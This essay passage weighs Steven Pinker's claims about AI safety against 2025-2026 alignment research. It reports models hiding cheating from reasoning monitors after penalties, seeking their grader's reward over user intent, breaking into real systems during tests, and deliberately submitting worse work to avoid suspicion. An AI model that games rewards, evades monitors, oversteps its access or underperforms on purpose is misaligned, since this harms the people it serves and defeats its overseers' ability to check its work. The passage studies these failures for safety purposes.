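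This kind of training made the problem look solved on those three tests, but it brought little improvement on a broader automated audit that didn't resemble the training examples. Anthropic had already used it in two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

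The researchers got better results from a less obvious remedy, training the model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. This reduced misconduct on the three tests as much as the larger set of test-like examples had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did best on the broader audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers did not have Claude revise each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misconduct was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

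In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories related to blackmail. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This is the best public evidence of removal, and it fits Pinker's picture of engineering well. Anthropic's staff found a fault, saw that their first fix was superficial and looked for one that also improved behaviour they hadn't trained on.

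But Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewards cheating. The methods also didn't prevent all serious misconduct by agents. Anthropic has used them in its released models since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during one of the faulty hacking tests. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the attack was allowed because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.

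### Penalties that hide the evidence

Some repairs make a fault harder to see, as Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A model they were training on programming tasks had learned to cheat on the tests, and it often stated its plan in its written reasoning. They had another model, GPT-4o, check that reasoning for cheating. This monitor caught 95 percent of the main kinds of cheat, compared with 60 percent when it was given only the first model's actions.

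Baker and colleagues also used the monitor in training, penalising the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. This helped a little at first, but as training continued, the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating. They recommended that developers not apply strong penalties to written reasoning, because the reasoning is too useful as a source of warnings.

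A calculation with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average of 3 points, while a cheat earns 10 points but loses 20 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 60 percent of cheats, they average 10 − 12 = −2 points, less than honest work. But the model words its reasoning differently from one attempt to the next, and some cheats come with reasoning that looks innocent. If the monitor catches only 20 percent of those, they average 10 − 4 = 6 points, twice as much as honest work. Training will reinforce these cheats, even if the model never planned to deceive anyone. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that further training can make a model less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor.

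Google later found the same effect in a training run where it had accidentally applied such a penalty. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, but the grader could also see the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says the run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone counting them would have thought the penalty was working.

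Features of the model's solutions that tend to go with cheating became 26 percent more common, and the share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If cheating itself grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 cheats at the start, there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned cheats would have risen from roughly 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing its cheats about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

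Google found this error and published it, so other developers can learn from the figures. That counts in Pinker's favour, since he expects competent engineers to find their mistakes. But knowing about a danger doesn't always prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company works hard to avoid training on written reasoning, yet by the spring of 2026, a year after OpenAI's warning, it had found that it had accidentally done so in some runs. It traced the problem to several errors in how its training software was set up and added technical safeguards. A critical essay, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, argues that selecting against the cheating that developers can see may just teach a model to misbehave in ways they are likely to miss.

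Several findings suggest that concealment could become a bigger problem in released models, although none proves that it has:

- Digital Applied reports that in training tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high, Fable 5 showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 percent of episodes. In 6 percent, it actively exploited this.
- According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its reasoning more reliably than nearly all of the company's earlier models. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor.
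- Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an even stronger ability to control its reasoning. Nobody knew when Google released it, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

Fable 5.2's low cheating rate is also less reassuring on closer inspection. peralice examined the few cases that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and found that the model had reported using slightly different numbers from those in its code, though the cases at first looked like the grader's mistakes. The model also cheated on a task with an accidental flaw. peralice tentatively concluded that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and that the big improvement is confined to obvious, planted opportunities to cheat.

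Developers can partly get round the problem by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. Anthropic found the signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2's audits this way. The signs appeared in 43 percent of transcripts, cheema reports, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The method can detect test awareness that the models may not have written down, but the rising figures also make good audit results harder to trust.

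### Faults that turn up elsewhere

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's evidence, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than a measured rate, but Lindsey has access to the company's research and no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

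The published experiments mostly support Lindsey's view. Sonnet 4.5 stopped blackmailing people but misbehaved elsewhere, and in Anthropic's earlier study of reward hacking, the model still misbehaved as an agent after safety training based on conversations. The success of the advice conversations is an important exception, and suggests that poor generalisation results partly from how developers choose their training examples, and that they can learn to choose better ones.

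Sometimes a fix creates a new loophole. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was piling disclaimers onto its answers, gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model had also begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from a version that hadn't learned these habits and changed the tasks. The correction was quick, came before release and apparently worked.

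New training tasks can also introduce faults faster than staff remove old ones. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During that time it flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for problems such as loopholes and impossible goals, and reinstated them only after repair. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

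Even after this overhaul, some of Mythos 5.1's training environments rewarded the model for guessing login details. Anthropic found that related cheating spread to environments the model hadn't trained on, and it removed the faulty environments from later runs. Anthropic had still reduced cheating overall. Across training as a whole, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in cheating about as rarely as any recent Claude model.

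Anthropic also tested what might have happened without these checks. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations based partly on the incidents of 2026, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic believes its work to find faulty environments prevented worse incidents. The experiment makes this plausible and strongly supports the kind of patient engineering Pinker describes. It also shows how much depends on checking every environment, because ordinary development produced the faulty ones.

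### What air crashes have that AI failures lack

Pinker's model for correction is the long fall in accidental deaths, and aviation is among the greatest successes. But even in aviation, a repair can fail if nobody knows the cause of the problem. After a Comet, the first jet airliner in service, broke up in January 1954, engineers made dozens of changes to guard against possible causes, and Comets returned to service in March. Another broke up two weeks later. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and simulated the pressure changes of repeated flights until the metal cracked. Manufacturers everywhere could use the result, because metal fatigue works the same way in every airliner.

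Some AI failures are as obvious as the Comet crashes were. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days. Others go unseen for months. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test, but Anthropic didn't find out until August. A July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Staff came across it while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

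Being able to replay the event gives AI investigators one great advantage over crash investigators. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly affected what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. These experiments corrected Anthropic's first account, in which the company had accepted the model's written statements that it believed it was in a simulation and had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures.

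The record can be misleading, though. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, which is a good reason not to depend on written reasoning alone.

The causes of AI failures are less stable than metal fatigue. Some persist, and rewarding a model for cheating is still as bad an idea as it was in 2016. But developers change the training tasks with every model, and Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the way Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real. More alignment training reduced this tendency, so developers may be able to treat the fault without fully understanding it, as the engineers who modified the Comet had hoped to do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science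 of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and says that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

Aviation also has outside investigators with legal powers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and question witnesses without an airline's consent. METR can investigate AI companies only with their consent. Its contract with Anthropic gives it more access than the six-day visit to OpenAI did. The contract runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. But Anthropic chose to grant that access, and another developer could refuse.

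Regulators can also ground every aircraft of a faulty type until its maker repairs it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both companies had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after their agents took unauthorised action online. Each company, though, decided for itself what to pause and when to resume.

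## How learned objectives changed the disagreement

Repairs to AI systems are hard to judge partly because nobody wrote down the aims that developers are trying to correct. In 2018 Pinker and his critics argued about machines that somebody had given a goal, such as keeping the water level behind a dam steady. A current language model gets its aims, so far as it has any, from the text it learned to predict, people's judgements of its answers and the rewards it earned on tasks. Its developers choose that material, but they don't write the objective the model's behaviour ends up serving.

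### Three places for an error

Suppose the company rebuilds its email program on a language model. An error can now arise in what staff ask the program to do, in the reward used to train it, or in its learned objective, which is the aim its behaviour comes to serve.

| Place | What might go wrong | How the company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A manager says "clear the inbox", and the program deletes the messages | Look at the result |
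| Training reward | Staff reward polite replies without checking the facts, and the program becomes polite and inaccurate | Check the facts in highly rewarded replies |
| Learned objective | Specialists check every reply in training and reward only good ones, and the program learns to satisfy whoever is checking | Watch what it does when it expects no check |

In the last row, the reward is correct. "Help the customer" and "satisfy the specialist" lead to the same replies throughout training, so a system with either aim gets the same reward. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when a system trained on a correct reward learns a different aim, and the difference shows only in new situations.

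Most of Pinker's 2018 examples concern instructions, whereas the boat that circled a lagoon, Facebook's formula and the flattering GPT-4o update involved errors in a reward or a score. A real failure can involve errors in more than one place, and a system trained on a wrong reward may learn an objective that matches neither the reward nor what its designers wanted.

The change also weakens some of the critics' older arguments. Russell's warning about omitted variables concerns an optimiser that is given an objective and pursues it thoroughly. A language model has learned from a great deal of writing about what people care about, so it can predict that they would object to an orange sky without a developer having to list the sky's colour. A trained network may also follow a loose collection of habits instead of maximising anything. In that case, the theorems about incomplete objectives describe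 the training procedure better than the resulting model.

### Understanding a request and acting on it

Pinker's claim that interpreting intentions is part of intelligence has held up well as a prediction about what AI systems would understand. Language models seldom make the kind of mistake he mocked with the robot and the lamp. Stories about literal-minded genies are a poor guide to these systems, and Pinker deserves credit for saying so when many people took such stories seriously.

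The gap in the claim has become easier to see for the same reason. METR found that o3 cheated even though it could say that cheating was not what the user intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example from a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for ability but not for safety. A user asked for an odd number, but data accompanying the request indicated that the grader, the automatic process that scores answers, would reward an even one. The model noted the conflict and satisfied the grader instead of the user.

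Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs. The grader's rule might also be good evidence of what the developers want, so a model that followed it might be trying to serve them. To rule out that explanation, researchers have to separate what the grader rewards from what people want, which ordinary training rarely does.

### The coin at the end of the level

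Experiments with video games had already shown that a correct reward can teach the wrong aim. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded a program for collecting the coin, which was what they wanted. The coin was at the far right of every training level.

When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program still avoided monsters and jumped over pits, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but pursued an aim that nobody had directly rewarded. The training levels could not have revealed this, because running right had always led to the coin.

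A language model can make a similar mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model examples of sums in which it had to ask the user for missing numbers. When they gave it complete sums, it tended to ask a needless question before answering.

These faults were harmless and arose in conditions the researchers had arranged, so they are weak evidence of how carefully companies work. The CoinRun fault was easy to repair. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go after it. More varied training is therefore a reasonable answer to goal misgeneralization when developers can think of a situation in which the right and wrong aims lead to different behaviour, and can reward the right behaviour there.

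### Models that side with their grader

Such a situation is much harder to find when the wrong aim is to please the grader. A system that correctly works out what the grader rewards will get the coin wherever the developers move it. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Training can't penalise reward-seeking as long as the model's beliefs about the grader are right.

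The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about its grader. They had a language model write thousands of invented documents, including style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their code. Since the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how a program runs, a copy that switched to the grader's style could hardly be trying to write better code.

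Each set of documents had to cover both parties because models in an earlier version of the experiment made inferences about people the documents didn't mention. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, so it adopted the style. The researchers also tested the finished method on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

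They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a single training run. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more on average, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The training seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular, rather than just making the model more responsive to anything it had read.

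The researchers also tested a more serious case than quotation marks, in which the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest and then found that it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other set swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

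| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues mostly compare odds instead of percentages, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much further. A rate of 87 percent means odds of about 6.7 to 1, and 9 percent means about 1 to 10. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of the model breaking its promise by about 68 for the late version and about 2 for the early version.

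The 9 percent may be the most worrying number in the table. In that condition the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the model was again going against its developers, this time by being honest. A tester who saw only those trials would have judged the model very trustworthy, because it kept its word 91 percent of the time, and would have had no reason to suspect that its honesty depended on the grader.

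These results don't show how the o3 that customers used would have behaved, because the tested versions had no safety training. The documents may also have had side effects, since the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set, perhaps because both mentioned honesty so often. The tests also covered only programming, where companies apply reinforcement learning heavily and models can often see how their work will be scored. The researchers treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task but not on another.

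Simply telling a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another is a worse test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test of its behaviour and wrote the code that users preferred. In another transcript, a model reasoned that it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that. It made the choice its developers would want, but it did so to earn reward, which was the motive the researchers were trying to detect.

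### Seeking reward without cheating

Meinke (2026), who worked on the o3 study, complains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that people confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking, when either can occur without the other. The circling boat hacked its reward but had no concept of a grader. A coding model would be seeking reward without hacking it if it noticed that it could cheat on a test, reasoned that the grader would probably catch it, and did the work honestly, as its developers wanted.

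The distinction matters for Pinker's claims about testing and correction. Testers can catch a model that cheats in front of them, but a competent reward-seeker behaves well where it expects a check and may behave badly where it expects none or a poor one. Punishing it for a fault may teach it only that graders dislike that fault in that setting, which would explain some of the narrow repairs that Anthropic found. Anthropic has also described a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

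Meinke reads the break-in at Hugging Face in the same way. Training had surely never rewarded agents for attacking that company, so they can't have been repeating something that had worked before. They decided to attack it by reasoning about how to score well. This fits what investigators found in the agents' written reasoning, though the agents' habit of helping one another also contributed to the break-in.

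Meinke goes further and says that models from different developers now tend to become reward-seeking. At least one result goes against this. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project from a training course, and Olmo 3 is much less capable than OpenAI's best system, so it doesn't cast much doubt on the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

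Training a model to cheat seems to make it much more responsive to graders. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, and a copy trained to cheat. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the copy. If a developer leaves loopholes in its training tasks, the model may therefore become more responsive to graders in general, as well as learning to exploit those particular loopholes.

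### Why varied training might make it worse

A formula from evolutionary biology helps to explain how a habit that nobody chose to reward can spread. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, relates the change in a trait from one generation to the next to how closely the trait goes along with reproductive success. If training repeated a model's attempts in proportion to the reward they earned, the equation would say that

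change in a trait's average = covariance of reward and trait / average reward.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The full equation also has a term for changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's attempts include reasoning about its grader, and those attempts earn an average of 0.7 points while the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.54 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives a rise of about 6 percentage points, so the share of attempts with this reasoning grows to 26 percent after one round. If the rewards stay the same, it will reach 88 percent after ten rounds. The reasoning need not cause the higher reward. It might be common in careful attempts that succeed for other reasons, as a neutral gene can spread because it sits next to a useful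 one.

Real training adjusts the numbers in a network instead of copying attempts, so the formula could fail there. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of the formula on a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers rewarded only correct answers and tracked 15 features of the model's internal activity, some of which initially correlated positively with reward and others negatively. They froze the part of the network that produced these features, so any change had to come from the model writing different answers. The formula accurately accounted for how the features changed over 20 training steps. The experiment was short and the features had no particular meaning, so it falls far short of showing that the formula can predict whether a model will lie.

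Apollo Research published a framework on December 3, 2026, with Teun van der Weij as lead author and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They predict that making training tasks more varied, while keeping the total amount of training fixed, will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

Training on a wider variety of tasks favors general habits over tricks that work on only one kind of task. In a simplified example, a model makes 10,000 practice attempts at a single kind of task. A trick that works only on that task and a general habit of working out what the grader wants can each be rewarded up to 10,000 times. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, while the general habit can still be rewarded up to 10,000 times.

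The CoinRun repair may not work everywhere. Varied training should remove habits like running to the right, but it may do so partly by replacing them with attention to the grader. However, doing what the user intended also works across many kinds of task, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from tasks where the grader makes mistakes, because it scores higher on them. Developers can reduce that advantage by finding and repairing those tasks, which is ordinary engineering of the kind Pinker describes, if they can do it thoroughly enough.

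Developers can also try to use the same mechanism to spread good traits. In 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for truthfulness and similar qualities, had improved a model's behaviour well beyond those scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. Its behaviour improved in subjects outside its training and on general alignment tests, and it better resisted instructions to play a harmful character. The same training had much weaker effects on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their invented training examples weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

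This is encouraging evidence that training can shape a model's general character. But a reward-seeking model might also do well on tests of truthfulness if it recognised what they were measuring. Changing a model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would be a better check on whether its character has really improved.

### Written charters

Developers have gone back to writing goals down. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes faithfulness to intent as the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, the model should serve what people value and usually treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that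 more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Pinker could fairly recognise his own view in the Spec. Unlike an order to make paper clips, it has many goals, expects them to conflict, and relies on the model to work out what people mean.

The Spec also differs from the objectives in Russell's argument, because no machine maximises its text. It affects a model through the training OpenAI bases on it. Staff or other models have to turn "care" into examples and scores, and a grader has to decide whether each answer deserves a reward. Errors can enter here even if everything in the Spec is wise. The model may then learn to be caring, or to write what a grader accepts as caring, and the Spec can't determine which.

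The experiments on o3 roughly test this problem. The invented documents described the wishes of OpenAI's leadership in detail, much as a charter would, and the late version of o3 mostly followed the grader when it conflicted with those wishes. OpenAI hadn't yet trained that version to respect such documents, so the result doesn't show that charters are useless. Anthropic's work on blackmail suggests that charters can help a good deal when developers also teach the reasons behind them, and OpenAI says it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter.

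Whatever the model learns, a charter also gives outsiders a standard for judging the developer, as OpenAI's Model Spec did in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users.

### Pinker and Alexander in the autumn of 2026

On September 20, 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used X to challenge Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reward clever lines more than truth. In the letter's subtitle, he grants that "the dangers of AI are real" but suggests that predictions of doom may be counterproductive. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paper-clip machine.

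Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He read Pinker as arguing against superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, and began with Pinker's argument about the nature of intelligence. Pinker had objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Pinker had told Russell much the same in 2020.

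Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will eventually pass humans. He conceded that progress will level off at some point, but saw no good reason to expect that just below the human level. He also reviewed Pinker's record on the limits of AI. In 2022 GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon. Later models managed both, and in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

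Alexander's argument is stronger on this point. He also claims that mental abilities rise together in both animals and AI models. That claim is less well supported for AI, because developers expand many parts of a model's training at once. But Pinker underestimated how much the models would improve.

Alexander's account of rapid progress supports Pinker's old claim that a capable machine would understand its instructions. Pinker's own examples of chatbots failing at simple reasoning had made that claim look weaker. Neither kind of evidence settles whether a model that understands people will do what they want.

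On November 23, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He first criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander wrote with others for the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

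*AI 2027* differs from the paper-clip story, though Pinker presents it as the kind of scenario he was already sceptical about in *Enlightenment Now*. The scenarios he called self-refuting needed careless engineers and a machine that misread its instructions. In *AI 2027* the machine got its aims from training, understands people very well, and appears safe because it behaves well for as long as it needs to. The argument that the scenario refutes itself therefore no longer applies. One can still find the story far-fetched, and Pinker's point that knowledge comes only from slow experiments is a reasonable objection to how fast it unfolds.

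The incidents of 2026 are evidence that models can pursue aims their developers didn't specify. They are weaker evidence that any model is waiting for a chance to seize power, and they don't confirm it.

Other accounts of the disagreement also focus on questions other than engineers and badly stated goals. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) says that both men think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban, but disagree about what kind of thing it is. Robbins reports that Pinker called Alexander's extinction estimates "moods with decimal points". In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Michael Shermer (2026) listed the topics of Pinker's November 27 appearance on his podcast as whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what superintelligence means and where estimates of extinction come from.

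Pinker and Alexander's argument is therefore only partly about the 2018 claim. Pinker still defends his dismissal of the paper-clip machine, and in the subtitle of his November essay he promises to separate AI safety from AI doom, a distinction that is compatible with ordinary goal errors. The two mostly argue about how powerful AI will become and how likely it is to kill everyone. A person could agree with Pinker on both questions and still think he is wrong about how reliably engineers catch errors in what their systems learn.

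Pinker wrote in his open letter that bets should be over verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. The disagreement about learned objectives offers predictions that developers could test. They could repeat the test of o3 on each new model, before and after its safety training, and publish how much the model's honesty depends on what it believes its grader rewards. If engineers are correcting the problem, that dependence should shrink even as models get better at working out what their graders reward.
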